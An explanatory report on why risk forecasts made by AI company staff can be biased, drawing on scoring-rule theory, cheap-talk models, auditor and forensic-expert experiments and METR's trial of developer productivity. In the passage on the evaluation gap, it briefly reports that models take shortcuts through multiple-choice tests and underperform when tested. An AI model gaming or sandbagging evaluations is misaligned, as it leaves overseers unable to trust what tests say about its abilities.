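# Biases of forecasts and risk estimates made inside the organization being assessed

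## Forecasts made inside and outside the organization: the basic ideas

Companies that develop artificial intelligence regularly ask their own employees to judge what a new model can do and how dangerous it might be. A company might ask, for example, whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. An employee who has worked with the model for weeks knows things about it that almost nobody outside the company does. But the company that pays this employee wants to release the model, and a "yes" may oblige it to add costly safeguards. Researchers who study internal forecasts want to know how they differ from outsiders' forecasts, in which direction they err, and when inside knowledge outweighs the bias that comes with it.

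Elicitation means asking people for probabilities or estimates by a set procedure, which specifies who is asked, the exact wording of the question, which answers respondents may give and whether they answer alone. Elicitation is internal if the respondents work for the organization being assessed and external if they do not. An outside reviewer who signs a nondisclosure agreement to see internal material is not clearly either one.

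The three-month question is ambiguous unless the procedure specifies its terms. "Replace" could mean doing most of a junior researcher's daily tasks, or doing the whole job for months without supervision. Employees could also assume that the model has today's tools or that it has better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. Two employees with the same opinion of the model can therefore give different answers because they interpreted the question differently. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked its staff a version of the question in early 2026 and specified modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

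### Calibration, bias and noise

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an employee gives a 20% chance to each of 50 statements about what coming models will do. If about 10 come true, she is well calibrated. If 25 come true, her probabilities were too low. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer, which is a problem for threshold questions because a company may ask them only once per model, in slightly different words each time. Good calibration also doesn't prove insight, since a person who knows only that one in five such statements comes true can say 20% every time and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones to expect. METR had run randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, and its reviewers were sceptical that people give calibrated answers about how AI affects their own work.

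Bias is error that is, on average, in one direction, while noise is scatter around the average. To illustrate the difference, suppose two panels estimate the length of a project that will last twelve months.

| Panel | Estimates in months | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five employees | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | −3 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Five outsiders | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

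Mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, and it equals bias squared plus variance (for the employees, 9 + 0.4). The basic case for asking insiders is that a typical employee has a lower mean squared error than a typical outsider, because the outsiders' ignorance adds more error than the employees' optimism.

Averaging the answers can reverse the comparison. If the members of a panel err independently, the expected squared error of the average of *n* answers is bias² + variance/*n*. With five people on each side, that comes to about 9.1 for the employees and 3.6 for the outsiders. Asking a hundred employees would barely help, since their average would still fall three months short. The employees' errors are also probably not independent, because colleagues read the same internal memos and talk to each other. Averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, just as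 it doesn't remove bias.

Mean squared error can be used for probabilities by counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An employee who gives the model a 10% chance of meeting the researcher standard has a squared error of 0.01 if the model fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A company deciding on safeguards may not want to, because underrating a dangerous model can do far more harm than overrating a harmless one.

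### How a company assesses its own model

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy stating which AI capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires new measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as an if-then commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy biological or other weapons of mass destruction, then the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time.

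The company defines the threshold, gathers evidence, judges the evidence and decides. Anthropic described its version of this process in the system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4.6. A model would cross the threshold for automated AI research if it could fully replace a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Internal teams tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counted the best score any snapshot achieved. They summarized their findings in a report, which a separate internal team criticized. Outsiders did some of the testing, and the company consulted external experts on the results. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided.

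Staff make judgements well before anyone answers a survey. They choose the wording of the threshold, pick the tests and decide what score would count as reassuring. A loosely worded threshold leaves more room for judgement at the end, when people who know the downsides of a "yes" must say whether the model has crossed it.

Test scores can be a company's main evidence for a while, but a test helps to rule out a capability only as long as the model fails it. Once the model passes, the company knows that the test was too easy to settle the matter, but it still doesn't know whether the model can do a researcher's job. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for a simple rule-out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on the survey of its employees. The model also scored close to 100% on Cybench,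 a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in cybersecurity.

Harder tests would restore some of the lost evidence, but judgement would still be needed because results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Models sometimes find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores, and in experiments they have also underperformed when tested. An expert has to judge how well a score predicts performance over months of open-ended work. This was still true after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that the later Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and people have to estimate that kind of closeness.

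### How the setting changes the answer

Two equally skilled people, one at the company and one elsewhere, may answer the three-month question differently because of incentives, who chooses to work at such a company, pressure within the group, and the employee's private information. The first three can bias an answer, while private information can improve it.

Incentives are the most familiar of these. An employee may hold shares, hope for promotion or want to see a year's work released. The company has incentives too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, while many of the possible harms would fall on other people. These incentives can lead people to weigh evidence unevenly without noticing, but people also skew forecasts on purpose, for instance to get a venture approved.

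Selection can bias an organization's forecasts without any pressure on its members. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to seek work at an AI company than people who expect little from it. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a similar case, a community that attracts people who think AI is important. One reason people think so is that they expect advanced AI to arrive early, so the community's average forecast will tend to be early even if every member gives a sincere opinion. A secret ballot would not remove this bias, because members held their views before anyone asked for a forecast.

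If the head of a team speaks first, later speakers may understate their doubts to agree. The psychologist Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, therefore recommends collecting each person's judgement confidentially before any discussion. This helps with group pressure, but the answers can still share an error that the group absorbed over months of working together.

Private information, by contrast, favors forecasts made inside the organization. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on unpublished tests. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. In one automated evaluation, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved with Anthropic's standard scaffold. An outsider working from the standard setup would have underestimated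 what the model could do on that task, however careful and impartial they were.

The combined effect of these influences depends on the question. An employee might tell customers that the model does the work of a junior engineer, and later tell the risk team that it falls well short of one. She has overstated what the product can do and understated the danger it poses. Both errors favour the company and would ordinarily be called "optimistic", but they misstate the model's ability in opposite directions. "Optimism" therefore needs a definition for each question. For a project schedule, it means a finishing date that is too early. For a sales claim, it means an ability rated too high, and for a danger threshold, it means too low a probability of crossing it.

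Some employees will be biased in the opposite direction. A researcher who joined the company because of worries about dangerous AI may overestimate the probability of crossing, and so may anyone who fears being blamed for missing a warning. Selection for people who expect fast progress would also raise the answer to the three-month question, while commercial incentives would lower it. The net effect cannot be worked out from a list of motives. Kokotajlo criticizes the habit of noticing one bias, adjusting the estimate by an amount that feels right, and never looking for biases in the other direction. Estimating the net effect requires forecasts with known outcomes, or a fair comparison between insiders and outsiders on the same question.

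### Inside view and outside view

In psychology, the terms "inside view" and "outside view" refer to methods of forecasting, not to whether the forecaster belongs to the organization. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people, the obstacles and the progress so far. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and starts from the record of similar cases, known as a reference class. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios makes their forecasts overly optimistic.

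The standard illustration comes from a team Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared. Fox, whose own estimate had been in line with the others, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The group discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish and was never used.

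Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, and one anecdote could not establish a general rule. He argues that forecasters should start with a baseline from the record of similar cases, then adjust it for what is special about their own case. Kahneman and Lovallo claimed that, when people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) repeated that line from a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, and asked whether people overestimate technical change for the same reason.

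Fox was as much an insider as anyone on the team, and he was the one who held the outside-view data. He had simply never connected it with his own forecast until Kahneman asked. Being an insider concerns where a person works; taking the inside view concerns how a person reasons. On the three-month question all four combinations are possible:

| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reasons from weeks of using the model on the team's own projects | Checks how earlier staff predictions about earlier models turned out |
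| Outsider | Tries the public version and reasons from the mistakes it makes | Looks up how long other technologies took to replace a comparable job |

A company can therefore get an outside view from its own staff by asking for one, and hiring outside reviewers does not guarantee it.

For AI, the harder problem is often finding a reference class at all. Nobody has a record of past cases in which machines took over AI research. Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, deference to surveys or just a feeling that something sounds too strange. He argues that the term gives these methods a credibility that has been established only for reference classes, and he would drop both "inside view" and "outside view". A reviewer of his essay replied that the broader distinction is still useful if people say which method they mean.

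Extrapolating from past progress can mislead forecasters. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that AI researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while a small informal poll suggested that most subfields had covered only 5 to 10% of the remaining distance in the previous twenty. At that pace, the rest would have taken roughly two to four centuries. Grace suggested that asking for a date might invite the inside view and its usual optimism, but she also listed other explanations, including that researchers had good reason to expect acceleration. Progress did accelerate, and the extrapolation now looks far too slow. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 leading systems were performing at gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

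## What theory predicts about a forecaster with a stake in the answer

Economists and computer scientists have built models of experts who care about what happens after they give a forecast. These experts know exactly what they believe and choose what to report. The models therefore describe most employees poorly, because employees may bias a forecast without noticing. But a reader can use them to calculate how far a given stake would move a forecast, and to work out what an organization could do about it.

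### Paying for accuracy when the forecaster has a side stake

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes a forecaster based on her forecast and the outcome. Under the standard definition, restated in Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a rule is proper if an honest report gives the forecaster her best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

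Let *q* be her true belief and *r* her report. Her expected loss is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *r* = *q*, so with nothing else at stake she reports what she believes.

Now suppose that she also pays a cost *c* per unit of reported risk, perhaps because a higher figure delays a release she has worked on. A bank whose own risk model determines how much capital it must hold has a stake of roughly this form. If she puts weight *k* on her Brier loss, she wants to minimize

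*k*[(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] + *cr*.

The slope of this expression is 2*k*(*r* − *q*) + *c*. Setting it to zero gives her best report:

*r* = *q* − *c*/(2*k*).

With *q* = 0.30, *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.40, she reports 0.10. Her total expected loss is then 0.29, compared with 0.33 if she had honestly reported 0.30 (0.21 in Brier loss and 0.12 from the side stake).

Doubling the weight on accuracy halves the distortion, but no finite weight removes it, because a lie adds the square of its size to her expected Brier loss while her gain is proportional to its size. Shading by 0.01, for example, adds 0.0001 to that loss and saves her 0.004. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove more generally that if a decision depends at all on what experts believe, no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation by experts with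 a stake in the decision. The unavoidable distortion grows with the size of the stakes relative to the budget and with how sharply the decision responds to beliefs. Their example is a city that consults climate scientists before it invests in flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company overstates the risk, and one whose property would lose value if the barriers were built understates it.

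If the company knows the stake, it can easily undo a constant distortion, in this example by adding 0.20 to every report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that under the Brier score, a stake proportional to the report shifts all reports by the same amount, so one published number can restore calibration. The correction fails only for forecasters who believe the risk is below 0.20, because they all report zero and nobody can tell their beliefs apart.

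A stake tied to a threshold is harder to correct. Suppose the employee doesn't care about the figure itself but wants to avoid safeguards that start at a reported risk of 0.20, and avoiding them is worth 0.01 to her. If her true belief is between 0.20 and 0.30, she will report just under 0.20, because she loses less than 0.01 by lying. A report of 0.19 could therefore reflect a belief of 0.19 or 0.29, and adding the same constant to every report can't correct for both.

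Lovén and Tarkoma would move the trigger instead of correcting the reports. If safeguards started at a reported 0.10, an employee who believed the risk was above 0.20 would have to understate it by more than 0.10 to avoid them, and would no longer benefit from doing so. Employees who believed it was between 0.10 and 0.20 would still report just under 0.10, but the company would apply safeguards in exactly the cases it meant to. To place the trigger correctly, the company has to know how much its employees care about the decision compared with being accurate. Learning this from past forecasts is slow, because detecting a distortion of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes. A distortion of 0.10 would take roughly a hundred, far more than a company's threshold questions are likely to supply.

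Boutilier proposes offsetting the forecaster's stake. In his example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays the forecaster an ordinary score for accuracy, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the choice of venue, which removes the reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the mayor knows each of those gains only to within some margin, the forecaster can gain at most twice that margin by lying.

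Suppose an organization can't tell which of two different stakes a forecaster has, and a forecaster with either stake could hold any belief. Cowgill (2026) shows in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* that a scheme that asks only for beliefs can then keep everyone honest only if the organization ignores the forecast when it decides, however close the two stakes are. The organization can avoid this problem by also asking forecasters about their stakes, though it may have to pay more for truthful answers.

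These results also assume that forecasters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk may misreport under a quadratic rule such as Brier's even with no stake in the decision (*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026).

### When nobody scores the forecast

Many employees who answer a staff survey face no scoring rule, so *k* is zero. The formula above then implies that they should report the lowest possible risk, but a manager who understood this would ignore their answers. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the listener can't verify.

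*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges become wider as their interests diverge, until the sender can convey nothing.

Wolitzky (2024) solves a simple case in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. This report reverses the direction of the bias, so that an employee wants the company to act as if the risk were *b* lower than it is. Every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the company's action and the action that side prefers.

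Suppose an employee sends one of two messages, "low" for risks below *x* and "high" for risks above it. The company acts on the average risk in the reported range, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". An employee who sees a risk of exactly *x* must be indifferent between the messages, so her preferred action, *x* − *b*, must lie midway between the company's two responses, which gives *x* = ½ + 2*b*. Repeating the calculation with more messages gives the following limits.

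| Difference in preferred action, *b* | Most ranges the employee can convey | Risks covered by the most reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The most reassuring message is the least precise because the employee would like to send it anyway. An alarming message can be more specific because it goes against her interest. Even when *b* is only 0.01, the most reassuring message covers too wide a range of risks to show whether the risk exceeds 0.20.

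In this model, the company knows the employee's bias and discounts what she says, so it loses detail but doesn't systematically underestimate the risk. A real manager who takes "low" at face value will lose detail and also systematically underestimate the risk.

A conflict of interest makes answers to some questions less reliable than answers to others. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that either good is excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. In his example, learning which good is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an employee who wants a model released might honestly rank two dangers even if her estimate of either one is worthless.

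Forecasters also shade less when others can check their evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum, and company forecasts usually fall between them. An employee can shade her general impression of a model much more easily than she can shade a logged test result.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, an employee can often affect the event she is forecasting. This matters most in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees who disagree about the project's chances, and each can spend effort to make success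 more or less likely.

Optimists buy contracts on success and then help the project along, while pessimists bet against it and hold it back. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides offset each other, but what remains can still affect the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure effort by how far it shifts the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A given shift changes the probability most when the probability is near one half. A shift of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points at 50% but only about 0.9 at 10%.

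In their two-trader version, when the market price is below one half, the optimist's belief is closer to one half than the pessimist's. The optimist therefore gains more from each unit of effort and puts in more of it, which makes an unlikely project somewhat likelier to succeed. Above one half, the pessimist puts in more effort, so in both cases a manager who opens the market to learn the project's chances also changes them. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave the size of the effect to future work, which would need trading records from real company markets.

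In models where traders take the price as given, nobody trades just to move it. In practice, an employee might buy contracts to make a project look healthy and keep its funding. This is price manipulation, which distorts the forecast directly. Outcome manipulation means changing the event being forecast, as when an engineer who has bet that a model will fail a capability test leaves its scaffolding in poor shape.

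Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the similar example of an in-house market on a product release, which may reward sabotage. They identify the scoring rules that never reward an action harmful to the organization. With *n* participants, a scheme with this safeguard can cost on the order of *n* times as much as one without it.

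### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If an employee warns that a model is dangerous and the company adds safeguards, nobody learns whether the model would have caused the harm she predicted if the safeguards hadn't been added. Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyze this kind of problem formally, according to Boutilier. In their setup, each possible decision has its own uncertain result, and the organization observes only the result of the decision it takes.

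Scoring the forecast against whatever happens makes things worse. Suppose a reported risk of 0.20 or more triggers safeguards that cut any risk to 0.02, and the company applies the Brier score to the observed outcome.

| Belief about the risk without safeguards | Report | Safeguards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 (honest) | Yes | 0.098 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.052 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | No | 0.222 |
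| 0.10 | 0.10 (honest) | No | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.052 |

An employee who cares only about her score reports 0.20 in both cases. That is the lowest figure that triggers safeguards, and she wants them triggered because a safe model is easy to predict. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes how, in general, rewarding accuracy gives forecasters a reason to steer decision makers toward predictable actions. In this example that means more alarm, whereas a commercial stake would produce less.

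Researchers have found several ways to restore honesty, each with conditions. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a result by Chen and colleagues that a scoring rule can stay strictly proper if the organization takes every possible decision with some probability, whatever the forecast. The organization would then sometimes have to release a dangerous model without safeguards after a warning, so that the warning could be scored. Hudson has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, which removes their incentive to influence the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a forecaster will report honestly if she receives a share in how well the decision turns out plus a small bonus for accuracy. A large private stake in the decision could still outweigh that share.

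A company can also choose questions whose answers it can learn whatever it decides, a condition on which Cowgill's results depend. In his example, a manufacturer learns the demand for its product whether or not it expands its factory. The question of whether a model can replace a junior researcher within three months comes close to meeting this condition, since safeguards need not stop the company from checking, but a forecast of catastrophic harm does not meet it.

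### A biased panel against a noisy one

A threshold can change which panel is better to ask. Suppose that a model's true risk is 0.25 and that safeguards start at 0.20. Insiders' estimates are too low by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Outsiders' estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 0.15. Both panels' errors are normally distributed.

The insiders' mean squared error is 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125 and the outsiders' is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the insiders are better by that measure. But the insiders' estimates centre on 0.15, one standard deviation below the threshold, so an insider reports a crossing only about 16% of the time. The outsiders' estimates centre on 0.25, a third of a standard deviation above the threshold, so an outsider reports a crossing about 63% of the time.

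Outsiders raise more false alarms than insiders when the model is safe enough. If the true risk is 0.15, an outsider raises one about 37% of the time and an insider almost never does.

| | One insider | One outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0125 | 0.0225 |
| Reports a crossing at a true risk of 0.25 | 16% | 63% |
| Reports a crossing at a true risk of 0.15 | 0.1% | 37% |

Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is and how often models cross the threshold. If a model is equally likely to have a risk of 0.25 or 0.15, the outsider is better as long as a missed crossing is more than about 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in ten has the higher risk, the outsider is better only if a missed crossing is more than about seven times as bad.

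The outsider's advantage in catching crossings is also limited to true risks close to the threshold. At a true risk of 0.35, both forecasters report a crossing 84% of the time, and at higher risks the insider catches more.

Adding more insiders makes the problem worse. If nine insiders err independently around their shared bias, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.017. When the true risk is 0.25, that average indicates a crossing only about 0.1% of the time, because averaging removes the noise that occasionally pushed a single insider's estimate over the threshold. The average of nine independent outsiders would detect 84% of crossings and reduce false alarms to 16%.

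One insider could match those nine outsiders if the company knew about her bias and added 0.10 to her estimate. This correction is safest if the bias comes from habit. Employees who deliberately keep their estimates under the threshold can lower them further once they learn of the adjustment, unless someone penalizes them for inaccuracy. The company also needs past cases to estimate the bias, and a bias measured on one question may not apply to another.

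The pattern reverses when insiders are rewarded for raising an alarm. If they fear blame for a missed warning and overestimate the risk by 0.10, they almost always report a crossing when the true risk is 0.25, but they also raise a false alarm 84% of the time when the true risk is 0.15.

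## Experiments on people who judge what they have a stake in

In theory, an employee who wants to avoid safeguards would report a risk just under the threshold that would trigger them. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly reported readings just under the limit, and a team of economists measured how far those readings were from the true levels.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they inspect

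Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water and sends the readings to the state regulator. The regulator can close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification. But regulators, auditors and plants all told economists that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

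Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The economists randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

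- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

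Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the checkers found 59% over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

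| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by independent checkers | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the result can't be due to honest firms being keener to join the new system.

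Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

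Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay, because they introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business even with a fixed fee. The best evidence on a single part is for accuracy pay, which started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. That comparison wasn't randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

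These auditors did not work for the plants, so their reports count as external elicitation. The reports were still biased because the plants chose and paid the auditors. An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside reviewers creates a similar incentive.

### Experts who believe they are objective

Forensic psychologists, who assess how dangerous an offender is, have more room to be biased without noticing than auditors, who know when they have invented a reading. Earlier field studies found that these psychologists' opinions tend to favour the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies can't explain why, because lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side.

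Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning each expert to a side themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' case files, and told some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. All the experts attended a two-day workshop and scored the same four files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

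Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The difference was about three points on a checklist of psychopathic traits, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. It was smaller on the second instrument, which leaves less to the expert's interpretation. Some experts showed no bias, but most pairs from opposing sides differed by more than chance could explain, as UVA Health reported. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores to compare with the others', but the experts still did not accept that they had been biased.

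Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge how credible a child's allegation of sexual abuse was. They told participants they were working for the defence, the child's side or the court. The final ratings did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the child's side. Otzipka and Volbert had planned to recruit at least 206 people, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. They also describe two earlier teams that tried to create the bias with letters from the opposing parties, only one of which succeeded.

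Bias in choosing evidence could matter in company risk reports even if the conclusion is unbiased, because outside readers mainly see the evidence that employees chose to include.

### Does a reward for accuracy remove the bias?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside their side's interests when they would gain by doing so. In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors each read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, although nobody's real pay depended on the answer.

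The next experiment used real money. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first made recommendations that both the buyer and the seller saw. The researchers then asked the advisers to say privately, and as impartially as possible, what they thought the company was worth. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

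The private valuations were still biased. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. That gap of $7.8 million was no smaller than the gap in their public recommendations. For example, sellers' advisers had publicly recommended $20.0 million as the highest price a buyer should consider, while buyers' advisers had recommended $12.6 million.

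Neither the buyer nor the seller would see these private valuations, so the advisers had nothing to gain by slanting them. The most likely explanation is that working for one side had changed what they actually believed.

The advisers knew they might be biased, but they greatly underestimated by how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In a third experiment with the same company, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

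These results call for caution because the reward was small and the advisers gave their private valuations after making public ones, so some may have wanted to stay consistent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it would affect working professionals even more. An employee who has spent months telling customers how good a model is may also find it hard to give the risk team a fresh opinion.

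### Dishonesty and sincere bias need different remedies

A forecaster can be biased without knowingly misreporting, because her interests can influence what she sincerely believes. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this influence "moral seduction" when it is gradual, and argue that professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

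Random checks, penalties and pay for accuracy can deter dishonesty, but they do much less to reduce sincere bias, because the forecaster thinks she is already giving the most accurate answer she can. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman make this criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Similarly, a confidential survey can't reveal a worry that an employee has sincerely talked herself out of.

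Asking people to reason more carefully has not helped much either. Otzipka and Volbert told half of their participants to list the possible explanations in a grid and check each piece of evidence against all of them, a method developed for intelligence analysts. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or to which evidence participants emphasized. In earlier experiments they review, telling people to consider information on both sides also failed to remove the bias.

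Reducing the room for interpretation looks more promising, since Murrie and colleagues found a smaller bias on the more structured instrument. An AI company could do this by defining in advance what a model must do to count as replacing a junior researcher. It could also give the judgement to someone with no stake in the answer, which Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude may be the only way to eliminate the conflict of interest. A company can't correct the estimates afterwards by asking employees how biased they are, because the advisers greatly underestimated their own bias.

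The Gujarat reform could have reduced both problems, since it ended the auditor's dependence on the plant and made false readings riskier. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that dishonesty was a large part of the trouble there. People who give more accurate answers as soon as they are paid for accuracy probably knew that their earlier answers were wrong.

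### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be badly wrong about their own work when no employer wants a particular answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI helped.

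The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The table scales the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

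| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Prediction by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Prediction by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Measured result | 119 |

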